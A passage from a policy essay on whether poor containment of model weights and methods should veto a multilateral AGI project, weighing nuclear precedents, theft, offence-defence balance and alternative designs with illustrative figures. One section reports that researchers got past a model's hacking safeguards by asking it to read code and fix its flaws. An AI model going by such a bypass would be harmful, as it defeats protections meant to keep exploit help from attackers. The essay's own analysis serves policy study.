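Stolen plutonium is used up after a few bombs, but a thief can copy a model's weights freely and is limited only by how many chips they have to run them on. Chips are therefore the nearest equivalent to bomb material.

AI chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield compares the AI supply chain with the goods on the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their nuclear exports. Each of the group's dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three, so a few governments could cut off a customer almost completely. A cut-off would also take effect sooner, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, while plutonium decays so slowly that a stockpile lasts for generations.

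In other ways chips are a poor substitute for nuclear fuel. Companies sell millions of them for ordinary business, and a customer can rent them in another country without importing anything. Fuel for most power reactors can't explode until someone enriches it further, which takes time and a specialised plant. But a data centre used to answer customers' questions could quickly switch to training a forbidden model, with little physical change.

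The compute needed to train a model of a given capability also shrinks over time. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, however good the design, but no such minimum is known for AI. If the compute requirement kept falling as fast as it did between GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 17,000 chips 21 months from now and fewer than 3,000 in three and a half years.

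Belfield accepts that his nuclear comparison depends on the need for huge, visible clusters. He says the comparison would be much less compelling if scaling up stopped improving models, if methods improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Methods have improved since he wrote in 2024, and developers are getting better at distributed training, but the leading models still need enormous clusters, so the comparison holds for now, at least at the frontier.

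### Which lessons carry over to AI

The timescales of the nuclear and aircraft cases do not carry over to AI. Khan's network was still selling centrifuge designs from the 1970s in 2003, and F-35s will fly for decades, so old secrets about both technologies keep their value. An AI method may be obsolete or common knowledge within months, so a single theft from an AI project would usually matter less than a theft from Urenco did. A spy who stayed in place for more than five years, as long as Su's conspiracy lasted, would matter more.

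Selling the product is also riskier with AI, because a model's answers can help train another model. Intelsat's users could not learn to build a satellite from making telephone calls through it, and Eurodif's partners could not work out gaseous diffusion from their uranium. Forethought expects AGI to be mainly a commercial technology, as satellites were, so the project would want many customers. Eurodif's arrangement would therefore protect an AI project less well than it protected France.

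The lesson that staff can spread technology carries over best to AI. Khan, the German engineers in Iraq and the Los Alamos spies all passed on what they had seen at work, and AI developers depend just as heavily on experienced staff. The lesson also applies to contractors. FDO in Amsterdam and the Australian firm with the default passwords were small companies far from the centre of their programmes, and a multilateral AI project would have many like them.

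Refusing to share a technology with a partner often gives it a reason to build its own. Britain built its own bomb after 1946, Europe built the Ariane rocket, and Turkey kept developing the Kaan fighter. Each effort took years because bombs, rockets and fighters need factories and tests. An excluded ally with plenty of chips could build a good AI model much faster, while one without chips might not manage it at all. A project should therefore worry most about offending members that have large clusters or make chipmaking equipment.

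Control of scarce equipment lasted longer than control of information in several of these cases. European engineers had Intelsat's data for years before they had a rocket, and nobody has built a second Large Hadron Collider, though the plans are published. For an AI project that leads in chips, control of the chips should also outlast control of information, except against rivals that already have large clusters.

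## When the spread of advanced AI does harm and when it helps

Libya and North Korea both bought centrifuge technology from Khan's network. Libya never got a plant working, while North Korea went on to enlarge its nuclear arsenal. The harm a leak does depends on who receives the technology and what they can do with it. The objection's second premise, that spread from a multilateral project would do grave harm, is therefore true of only some leaks.

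Critics worry about three kinds of harm. Dangerous abilities could reach people who would misuse them, a rival could steal the project's work and build on it less carefully, or the project could lose the lead it had planned to use to proceed cautiously.

### Misuse by new holders

Someone who obtains a model adds to the danger only if they want to do harm and the model lets them do something they couldn't already do with other tools. They also need whatever else an attack requires, such as laboratory skill or a way past the victim's defences.

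Evidence from 2026 suggests that spreading AI with hacking skills can both harm and help. In April Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too good at hacking for a broad release and gave it to a small group of companies so that they could strengthen their defences first, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). In June it released Fable 5, with extra safeguards, to the public. It kept the more powerful Mythos 5 for selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*.

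Amazon researchers soon got past Fable's safeguards. They had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. But according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic found that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding. If it is right, a criminal would not have needed Fable to find them.

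Stealing a leading model would matter more for long, complicated attacks, since official testers found the best open models well behind on these.

In biology, the most direct test found that access to AI models had little effect. The research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of those with access to AI models completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

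A lack of hands-on skill seems to have held the novices back more than a lack of information did. The trial is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have that skill, and about models released since mid-2025. Its results give reason to doubt that a leaked model would let almost anyone make a biological weapon, but a state laboratory or an experienced scientist might still gain a good deal from one.

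### Offence-dominant technology and the time to prepare

A technology is offence-dominant if its spread helps attackers more than defenders. The balance can change as the technology improves. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that tools for finding software flaws may favour attackers at first and defenders later, once defenders can find nearly all the flaws.

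Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. If attackers find each flaw with probability *a* and defenders with probability *d*, attackers will find an average of 20 × *a* × (1 − *d*) flaws that defenders miss.

| Chance that attackers find a given flaw | Chance that defenders find it | Average number of flaws only attackers find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.8 |
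| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 90% | 1 |
| 90% | 50% | 9 |

If a new model raises the share of flaws each side finds from 10% to 50%, attackers gain, even though both sides have the same model. If defenders use a better model first and reach 90% while attackers are still at 50%, only one dangerous flaw remains. The worst result in the table occurs when a thief gets the better model before the defenders do. In practice, two sides with the same model would tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. But defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, and an attacker may need only one.

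Delaying the spread of advanced AI by months can prevent a lot of damage because it gives defenders time to make repairs. If defenders fixed 15% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 52% would still be exposed after four months and 27% after eight. Protection against disease may come more slowly. If better ventilation reached 2% of the remaining public buildings each month, 85% would still lack it after eight months. The same delay therefore helps much more against hacking than against a new pathogen.

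*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, considers how to use such delays. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. Governments can deter or prevent harmful use, defend against it when it happens, and limit the damage afterwards. For hacking, this could mean prosecuting criminals, repairing software and keeping backups. Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on developers to become less effective as training a model with a given ability gets cheaper, so they want governments to prepare while it is still expensive.

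Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that using this period well is more realistic than trying to stop the spread. Leakage from a multilateral project would shorten the buffer. An undetected theft would be worse, because defenders would keep planning as if they still had the full period.

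A buffer also helps only the defenders who can use the technology. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that the EU got access to Mythos about two months after Anthropic began sharing it with American organisations. If the advantage lasted six months, European defenders would have had it for only about four. A project that let only its own staff use its best model would contain it better, but outsiders would be no better prepared when it spread.

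### A rival that builds on stolen work with less care

Theft makes a less careful rival more dangerous only if the rival has the chips to build on what it steals and the stolen work improves its abilities faster than its safety. Some methods improve both abilities and safety. For example, a recipe for training a model to follow instructions can also make the model easier to control. A project could publish its safety methods so that a thief would at least have them, but it couldn't make anyone use them.

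Competition can make even a careful rival reckless. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that compete to build powerful AI first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. A team with a large lead can be careful and still expect to win, but when the teams are close, each has more reason to cut precautions, especially if it would hate to see the other win. In the model, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other's abilities. A theft could therefore make the project itself less careful if its managers discovered that a rival had almost caught up.

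The model assumes that teams care only about winning, and it leaves out agreements between them. Real developers also answer to customers and governments, and a rival that had caught up might be more willing to negotiate limits than one that feared being permanently behind. Goldstein and Salib's case for a joint laboratory with China depends on that possibility. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be stronger, so this harm is more speculative than the misuse of hacking tools.

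### Losing the time meant for caution

MacAskill wants his project to be able to slow down at dangerous moments. In the earlier example, a rival eight months behind steals the project's methods and ends up three months behind. Before the theft, the project could have paused for six months of safety work and still been two months ahead, but after the theft the same pause would leave it three months behind.

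This harm occurs only if the project has a lead and intends to use it for safety. If the managers would have used those eight months to sell more products, the theft costs the members money but doesn't make the project less cautious. The bridge powers would start without a lead for theft to shorten.

The nearest rival also limits how long the project can pause. If another company was already three months behind, a thief who moved from eight months behind to three would not shorten the safe pause. A project with close competitors therefore gains little time for caution by keeping its technology secret, and would gain more from an agreement that they all slow down.

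### Spread as a check on power

A state or company that alone had AGI could use it to dominate everyone else. Abecassis and colleagues think that even without such a monopoly, countries that lack frontier AI must choose between dependency and weakness. If they buy American or Chinese systems, the supplier's government could copy sensitive data, degrade the service or withhold the best models. If they avoid those systems, they may fall behind in their economies, science and armed forces. If more countries had frontier AI, such pressure would be harder to apply, because customers could switch suppliers.

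They see wider spread of the technology as one benefit of joint development, because a country that controlled frontier AI alone would have little incentive to share it. They also expect security agencies to oppose the open release of more dangerous models.

Limiting power and preventing misuse call for different numbers of holders. A few independent suppliers could stop any one of them from dictating terms, and a hundredth would add almost no further protection. But the risk of misuse grows with each new holder. If each had a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the combined annual risk would be about 5% with five holders and 63% with a hundred. On these invented figures, it would be much better for a handful of countries to have the technology than for only one or all of them to have it.

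Leakage is a poor way to get that handful. Thieves are likely to be criminals or well-funded intelligence services, and a small country that obtained stolen weights would usually lack the chips to use them on a large scale. A theft by China might limit American power, but it wouldn't give Canada or the Netherlands more influence. The argument supports deliberate sharing with chosen countries much better than it supports weak security.

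### Sharing the useful parts and withholding the dangerous ones

Forethought's Intelsat report suggests sharing some technologies to prevent too much concentration of power, while restricting a small class that favours attack over defence. It leaves the question of how to do this to future work. Intelsat had an easier task, because a satellite and the rocket that launches it are separate machines. Members could have the satellite data while the United States kept the rockets, which were closely related to nuclear missiles.

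The harmful and helpful uses of a general-purpose AI model are harder to separate. Anthropic tried to do so with one model by selling it with safeguards as Fable and keeping it for vetted users as Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the reported bypass of Fable essentially consisted of asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. Defenders make the same request every day, and a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

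Anthropic later trained a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to a weaker model. As a result, honest programmers get less help from Fable, and many had already complained that the safeguards were too broad. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Toner agreed that developers can't completely fix them. Such filters also work only when customers use the model through the developer's computers, since someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters.

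Developers can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. This did not reduce the models' other abilities, and the missing knowledge was hard to restore, even with further training on 300 million tokens of such texts. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the request.

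This approach suits narrow knowledge, such as how to handle a particular virus. It suits hacking much less well, because skill at hacking comes largely from skill at programming, which customers want. An AGI that could do scientific research might also rediscover what its developers had left out.

For the most capable models, a project might do better to choose who can use them than to choose which abilities to share. At the G7 summit in June 2026, officials discussed a "trusted partners" system in which governments and their cyber agencies would vet organisations before giving them access, according to an anonymous diplomat cited in Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA*. The same month, OpenAI agreed to let the US government screen users of its new model, as Ruwitch and Simon (2026) report in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's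 most advanced AI model*. With vetting, a hospital or power company in a member country could use a model to strengthen its defences without receiving the model's weights. But whoever ran the vetting would also decide which countries could protect themselves this way.

### Whether membership removes the motive to build elsewhere

The Intelsat report also argued that countries inside a project would have less reason to develop their own frontier AI or release it openly. In June 2026, the United States showed its allies what being outside such a project would be like.

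On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it disabled both models for everyone. A person close to the company told The Irish Times that it had 90 minutes to comply. People close to the matter said that agencies within the department that issued the order had tested and approved Fable before its release. The order did not cover OpenAI's comparable models.

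Britain asked for an exemption, and Washington replied that there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). The US government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos was at first available only to the approved American organisations.

Allied leaders reacted as the author's argument would predict. President Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI as insurance against a breakdown in cooperation, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate* (2026). Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reported that the EU said the order underlined its need for "technological sovereignty". In the House of Lords, a British minister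 stressed the need for sovereign AI capabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

These were mostly statements, and building a frontier model is much harder. AI Frontiers points out that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still could not match OpenAI or Anthropic. It also notes that Europe had scaled down its plans for large AI data centres. The seven European governments behind EFAI launched their laboratory less than six months after the order, but European distrust of American technology companies was already growing before June, and nothing shows that the order caused the launch. EFAI is far too small to train a leading model. Exclusion gave the allies a stronger motive but did little in the short run to spread frontier technology.

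Membership would do even less to limit the spread of open models. Chinese companies release most of the best ones, and none of the US-led designs would include China at the start. If the US government cut off allied customers for longer, some would probably switch to those Chinese models, which would give the models' developers more revenue and influence. A project that kept allies supplied could prevent that switch, but it wouldn't stop Chinese companies from releasing their models.

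Membership would also have to guarantee access to the project's models. Britain was one of America's closest intelligence partners in 1946, when Congress cut it off from nuclear research, and it still is, but that closeness did not protect it then or from the June order. If a multilateral project had kept its models in the United States under ordinary American export law, the June order would have barred allied researchers from using their own models. Members who feared another such order would have good reason to keep a national programme in reserve. A treaty exempting members from American export controls, together with a working data centre outside the United States, would reduce that motive much more than a seat on the board.

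## Whether weak containment alone should rule a project out

The reader who raised the objection treated weak containment as close to a veto, whatever the project's merits. Governments could instead weigh it against the project's benefits. Weak containment could still be serious enough to decide the matter, but someone has to show how serious it is.

### Weighing the extra harm

Whatever governments chose instead could leak too, so the project is responsible only for the harm it adds. Governments should reject it because of weak containment if

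(*qM* − *qA*) × *H* > *B*

where

- *qM* is the chance of harmful spread under the multilateral project
- *qA* is the chance of harmful spread under the alternative that would realistically replace it
- *H* is the harm that such spread would do
- *B* is the project's other net benefits, meaning its advantages over the same alternative minus any drawbacks unrelated to spread.

Suppose, for illustration, that *qM* is 0.6, *qA* is 0.5, *H* is 100 points and *B* is 15. The project adds (0.6 − 0.5) × 100 = 10 points of expected harm, less than its 15 points of benefit, so weak containment doesn't rule it out, even though its technology will more likely than not spread harmfully. If the alternative were much more secure, with a *qA* of 0.2, the project would add 40 points of expected harm and would be ruled out.

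The first verdict rests on the assumption that a leak doesn't reduce the benefits. But some projects need a lead to deliver benefits such as time to slow down for safety work. Suppose that 10 of the 15 points of benefit depend on keeping the lead, and that harmful spread would end it. The project has a 40% chance of keeping its lead, so its expected benefit falls to 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 points. This is less than the 10 points of extra harm, so the project now fails.

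Weak containment therefore both adds expected harm and removes expected benefit in any design that relies on a monopoly. The more a project depends on its lead, the better its security has to be. The next table keeps *qA* at 0.5 and *H* at 100.

| Points of benefit that depend on the lead, out of 15 | Expected benefit if *qM* is 60% | Highest *qM* at which the project survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 65% |
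| 10 | 9 | 59% |
| 15 | 6 | 56% |

Nobody can estimate these chances to within a few percentage points, so governments can't use the calculation to decide what to do. But it does show that a critic needs evidence that the alternative would leak substantially less, as well as evidence that the project would leak.

The formula also assumes that a leak would do equal harm with or without the project, but a theft from a merged project could do more. If the project and the alternative each had a 50% chance of a harmful leak, but the project's leak would do 120 points of harm and the alternative's 100, the project would add 10 points of expected harm despite being equally secure.

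### MacAskill's comparison and his doubts

In his note for Forethought, MacAskill compares an international project, led by democracies and including the United States, with three alternatives.

| Alternative | What the international project might do better | What it might do worse |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | Limit any one country's power, have more legitimacy, share benefits formally, and perhaps gain a larger lead by pooling resources | Move slowly, make incompetent decisions, and find secrets harder to protect because more parties are involved |
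| Regulated private companies | Reduce racing and leave more time for safety if it gains a monopoly, and have better security because governments are involved | Concentrate power and innovate less |
| A global project led by the United Nations | Be easier to achieve, concede less to authoritarian governments, and avoid deadlock in the Security Council | Have less legitimacy, and probably leave out China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

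Security counts against the international project in only one of the three comparisons, and in its favour in another. MacAskill tentatively concludes that the project is the most desirable of the feasible options. His main hesitations, which do not include leakage, are that it would be very unusual, that bureaucracy might lead to bad decisions, and that it might concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would.

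He has since become less sure, for two reasons he gives in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software would speed up progress only modestly. He also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

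Both reasons reduce *B* and have nothing to do with leakage. If progress after AGI is gradual and companies have to make their systems reliable in order to sell them, the power to pause at a critical moment is worth less. If the lead in the example above were worth 4 points instead of 10, the expected benefit would drop to 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.6 points, and the project would fail by a wider margin. MacAskill's doubts therefore strengthen the objection.

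### A US-only project, private companies and the United Nations

The United States might well choose to build AGI alone. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. Such a project would involve fewer parties than an international one. By MacAskill's reasoning, that could make its secrets easier to protect, so the critic's case is strongest here.

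But a US-only project would exclude the allies. MacAskill lists ways they could press the US to let them join, including building an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that challenged Boeing. If AGI were still some way off, they could also threaten to sell model weights to China.

Suppose a US-only project has a 40% chance of a harmful leak and an allied project has a 50% chance. If the allies excluded from a US-only project build a rival with its own 20% chance of a harmful leak, the chance of at least one such leak rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52%, and the US-only project loses its 10-point advantage. This probably overstates the danger, since the allies' project would trail the American one and a thief would gain less from it. The allies might also be unable to build a rival at all. The critic's case is therefore strongest if the allies would accept being left out, and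 weaker if they have enough chips and money to build their own project.

Private companies are the most likely alternative, because they already exist. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. A multilateral project would have that help from the start, but governments could also give it to companies. *Should there be just one western AGI project* finds the effect of centralisation on security unclear, because a single project would have more resources to protect itself but might provoke larger attacks sooner, and government support or new security research could also protect several projects.

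Belfield outlines how regulation might close the gap. Companies would tell the government about a large training run before starting it, and later would have to submit a risk assessment or get approval. They would also report how they protect their weights, and the security requirements would become stricter as models became more capable, eventually with help from intelligence agencies. Only companies that complied could accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run. If a government did all this, its companies might be as secure as a multilateral project, with fewer foreign officials near the weights.

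Governments had not gone nearly that far by late 2026. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) notes that the safety accord six American companies signed at the White House in September has no formal enforcement mechanism. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called such voluntary commitments insufficient. They asked for an international body to set containment standards and register serious security incidents, and for developers to keep frontier models off outside networks at first. A few days earlier, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems.

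The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Testing alone would not stop a spy, but a government that can require companies to test their models could also require them to protect the weights. If governments do this, *qA* will fall, and a multilateral project will need better security to be justified. A fair comparison is between a well-run project and well-regulated companies, or between an average project and companies as they are now.

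A project led by the United Nations would probably be the worst at containing its technology. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that a project could keep its secrets if its researchers and managers came from nearly 200 countries. If the UN project had an 80% chance of a harmful leak and an allied project had a 60% chance, choosing the allied project would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and weak containment would be a reason to prefer the smaller project. The UN project's main advantage would be that China might join. China would then no longer be the most capable outside thief and rival, but its officials would have much closer access to the work.

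### Selling shares in the developer instead

Bostrom prefers an arrangement closer to the present one. In his open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and investors anywhere could buy shares. In one version, a single American company would sell several classes of shares with different voting rights. Rival governments and their citizens could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.

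If the project were a company, its shareholders would get profits and votes but not the model weights, just as Eurodif's partners got enriched uranium but not the enrichment technology. The company would hire its own staff, and the host government could insist on vetting them. Containment would probably be about as good as at any other regulated company.

Two details of Bostrom's proposal could weaken containment. He suggests placing some of the company's data centres abroad, as far as security allows, to discourage the US government from seizing the company. That carries the same risk of copying as MacAskill's foreign data centres. A company that sells shares to the public must also publish information about its business, and Bostrom acknowledges that this could reveal sensitive details to competitors.

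Bostrom hopes that countries with a stake in the company would feel less need to race against it. He doesn't currently expect this to stop rivals such as China from building their own systems, although it might reduce the urgency or scale of their efforts. He also notes that the host government might restrict foreign sales, which would give other countries a reason to build their own systems. In June 2026 the United States did restrict foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Under Bostrom's proposal, foreign investors in such a company would have kept their shares but lost access to its models.

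The case for a multilateral project over this model depends largely on whether the project could secure a ban on rival development. Bostrom argues that governments willing to agree to such a ban could just as easily ban rivals to a private company. He concedes that some might give up their own programmes for a joint project but not for an American corporation. If governments would accept a ban in either case, the company could offer much of the same benefit while giving fewer governments access to the weights. If too many would accept it only for a joint project, only the multilateral project could get a monopoly, which it would then have to protect.

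*Open Global Investment comparisons and criticisms* groups objections to Bostrom's model into claims that it won't work, won't do enough, or will have bad side effects. The model depends, for example, on governments not nationalising the companies. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argues that shareholders would push for speed over safety, and that a company with AGI would be powerful enough to block later reform. Bostrom asks his critics to compare the model with other politically possible options, including doing nothing. He says he is not strongly committed to it and could easily come to prefer another approach.

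### An agreed halt

Stopping frontier development would prevent leaks of future models, because there would be none to steal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted an agreement to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would aim to prevent the creation of superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers could build it safely, which might take decades.

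The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. That limit is a thousandth of the one in MacAskill's treaty and a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. People could still use existing AI systems.

The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. If that continued for three years, a training run at the compute limit could achieve what would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start, an amount greater than OpenAI used for GPT-4. Without limits on research, the coalition would have to lower its threshold every year until it was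 trying to monitor ordinary computers.

A halt would still leave some secrets to protect. The weights and methods of existing models would still be worth stealing, and inspectors with physical access to the chips might learn things their hosts wanted to hide. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead.

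Scher and colleagues are more worried about cheating. A member could run a secret project, or a country outside the coalition could keep developing advanced AI. Because the chips would still exist, a government that openly broke the agreement might build a dangerous system before others could respond. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the members would lose the benefits of present-day AI. Scher and colleagues also warn that once an AI system can do much of AI research, the coalition would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

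A halt that worked would probably contain the technology better than a multilateral project would. Suppose the halt had a 30% chance of breaking down and leading to harmful spread, compared with a 60% chance of harmful spread under the project. Choosing the project would then raise the chance of harmful spread by 30 percentage points, twice the benefit in the first example.

But governments may never agree to a halt, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will doesn't yet exist. If an attempt at a halt had a 10% chance of success, and the chance of harmful spread were 30% under a halt and 70% if private companies carried on, the overall chance would be 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 70% = 66%, which is worse than the project's 60%. The project's figure needs a similar adjustment for the chance that it never happens, since no group of governments has agreed to build AGI together either. The choice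 between a halt and a project therefore depends heavily on which one governments would accept, and both would be much more effective if China took part.

A halt by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

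MIRI's main objection to a joint project is the danger of the AI itself, not leakage. Its *Summary* (2026) says that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. On that view *B* is negative, because the project would be dangerous even if nothing leaked. To answer MIRI, supporters of a multilateral project have to show that it could make its systems safe, since better security would not be enough. A joint project could also follow the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending the halt might be a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution.

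### A project that speeds up AI

The comparisons so far assume that the project would build roughly what others would have built at about the same time. MacAskill wants it to go faster and get well ahead by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would happen otherwise. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner and says he would gladly make that trade for more control over its development. He expects far more work on safety to be possible once AI systems can do research, so he would rather have extra time after that point than before it.

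Developing a dangerous ability sooner makes a leak more harmful. Suppose that without the project, an American company would reach the ability in 24 months and a foreign rival would develop it independently eight months later. With larger training runs, the project reaches it in 12 months. If the project keeps the technology secure, its lead over the rival is 20 months, compared with eight for the company. If the rival steals the weights on the first day, the project has no lead, and the rival gets the ability 20 months earlier than it would have without the project. Defenders also lose those 20 months of preparation.

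A multilateral project might never carry out larger training runs than private companies do. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and doubts that governments would easily spend that much on one project, let alone ten times as much. The projections from Abecassis and colleagues imply a much lower figure, but a run ten times larger than any company's would be very expensive on either estimate. A project that only kept pace with companies would gain less time for caution, but a thief would also gain less by stealing its technology.

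### When a leak could justify a veto

Very high stakes alone do not justify a veto, because they make small differences in security matter a great deal but do not determine which option is safer. Suppose *H* is 10,000 points. If the project is one percentage point more likely than the alternative to cause harmful spread, it adds 100 points of harm, far more than a benefit of 15. If it is one point less likely, it prevents 100 points of harm, which is a strong reason to build it. The project may also reduce the risk of another disaster of the same size, such as a war or a dictatorship. Reducing that risk by two percentage points would add 200 points to *B*.

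A veto is much easier to defend if spread would do irreversible harm and nobody else would otherwise have the ability soon. The second condition makes *qA* almost zero. With a *qM* of 0.6, a *qA* of 0.05 and an *H* of 1,000, the project adds 550 points of harm, which hardly any benefit could outweigh. For example, the project might be years ahead of any other developer in building a system that could design a new class of weapon. Once others had copies of the system, governments could not recall them, and improving the project's security later would not help.

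The best reply is that companies and national projects leak too, because they also have to store weights, employ researchers and serve customers. In spring 2026 even the leading companies probably could not keep out a determined state. Rivals have also matched many new abilities within months through their own research, so a project will rarely be the only source of an ability for long. If a private company would build the same system six months later with weaker security, rejecting the project would delay the danger only slightly and might increase it.

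This reply works well against proposals to leave development to companies or to the United States alone. It doesn't work against a proposal to halt development, if governments could achieve that, because a halt would leave thieves far less to take. It is also weak when the project would bring a dangerous ability forward by years, because the evidence that rivals catch up quickly comes from developers with smaller leads.

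Governments could make this decision one model at a time, starting a project but refusing to train a particular model until the security was good enough for it. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the project would follow a responsible scaling policy, a plan that ties each increase in a model's abilities to stronger safeguards. The members would need two-thirds of the votes to adopt the policy, so the United States could not write it alone. Such a rule would let weak containment block a dangerous model while the members still worked together on less dangerous ones. It would work only if the members were prepared to stop while a rival carried on.

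### Which designs are most exposed

The following figures are invented, but they reflect how much technology each kind of project would have that could leak. The allied and global projects replace private companies that have a 50% chance of harmful spread. The trailing project replaces no companies, so the risk of leaks from the leading companies is the same with or without it, and the comparison includes only leaks from the project itself.

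| Design | *qM* | *qA* | *H* | Extra harm | Expected benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing the frontier, with no benefit that depends on a lead | 90% | 0% | 10 | 9 | 15 | Survives |
| Allied, with 10 of 15 points depending on the lead | 55% | 50% | 100 | 5 | 9.5 | Survives |
| Global, with all 30 points depending on a monopoly | 70% | 50% | 100 | 20 | 9 | Fails |

The global project fails even though its potential benefits are twice those of the others, because it has only a 30% chance of keeping the monopoly that produces them. MAGIC, the clearest example, would pass if its single facility and its refusal to give members the models could bring *qM* down to 55%. It would also do better if it denied large clusters of chips to everyone else, since a thief would then have little hardware to run the stolen model on.

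A partnership of bridge powers would be the least harmed by leaks, even with poor security, because it would have no lead to lose and its members could become less dependent on foreign developers without being first. Leaks would be a more serious problem if the partnership discovered an important new method, or if its models gave criminals abilities they could not get elsewhere.

Allied projects such as Belfield's and MacAskill's fall in between, and their results could easily change. Raising *qM* from 55% to 60% would make the allied project in the table fail. The location of its weights or the number of sites could make a bigger difference than that. MacAskill's version is more exposed than Belfield's because it would put half the chips abroad and try to move further ahead of everyone else. Its members could reduce their exposure by relying more on benefits that a thief cannot take away,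 such as guaranteed access to the models and a vote on how the project uses them.
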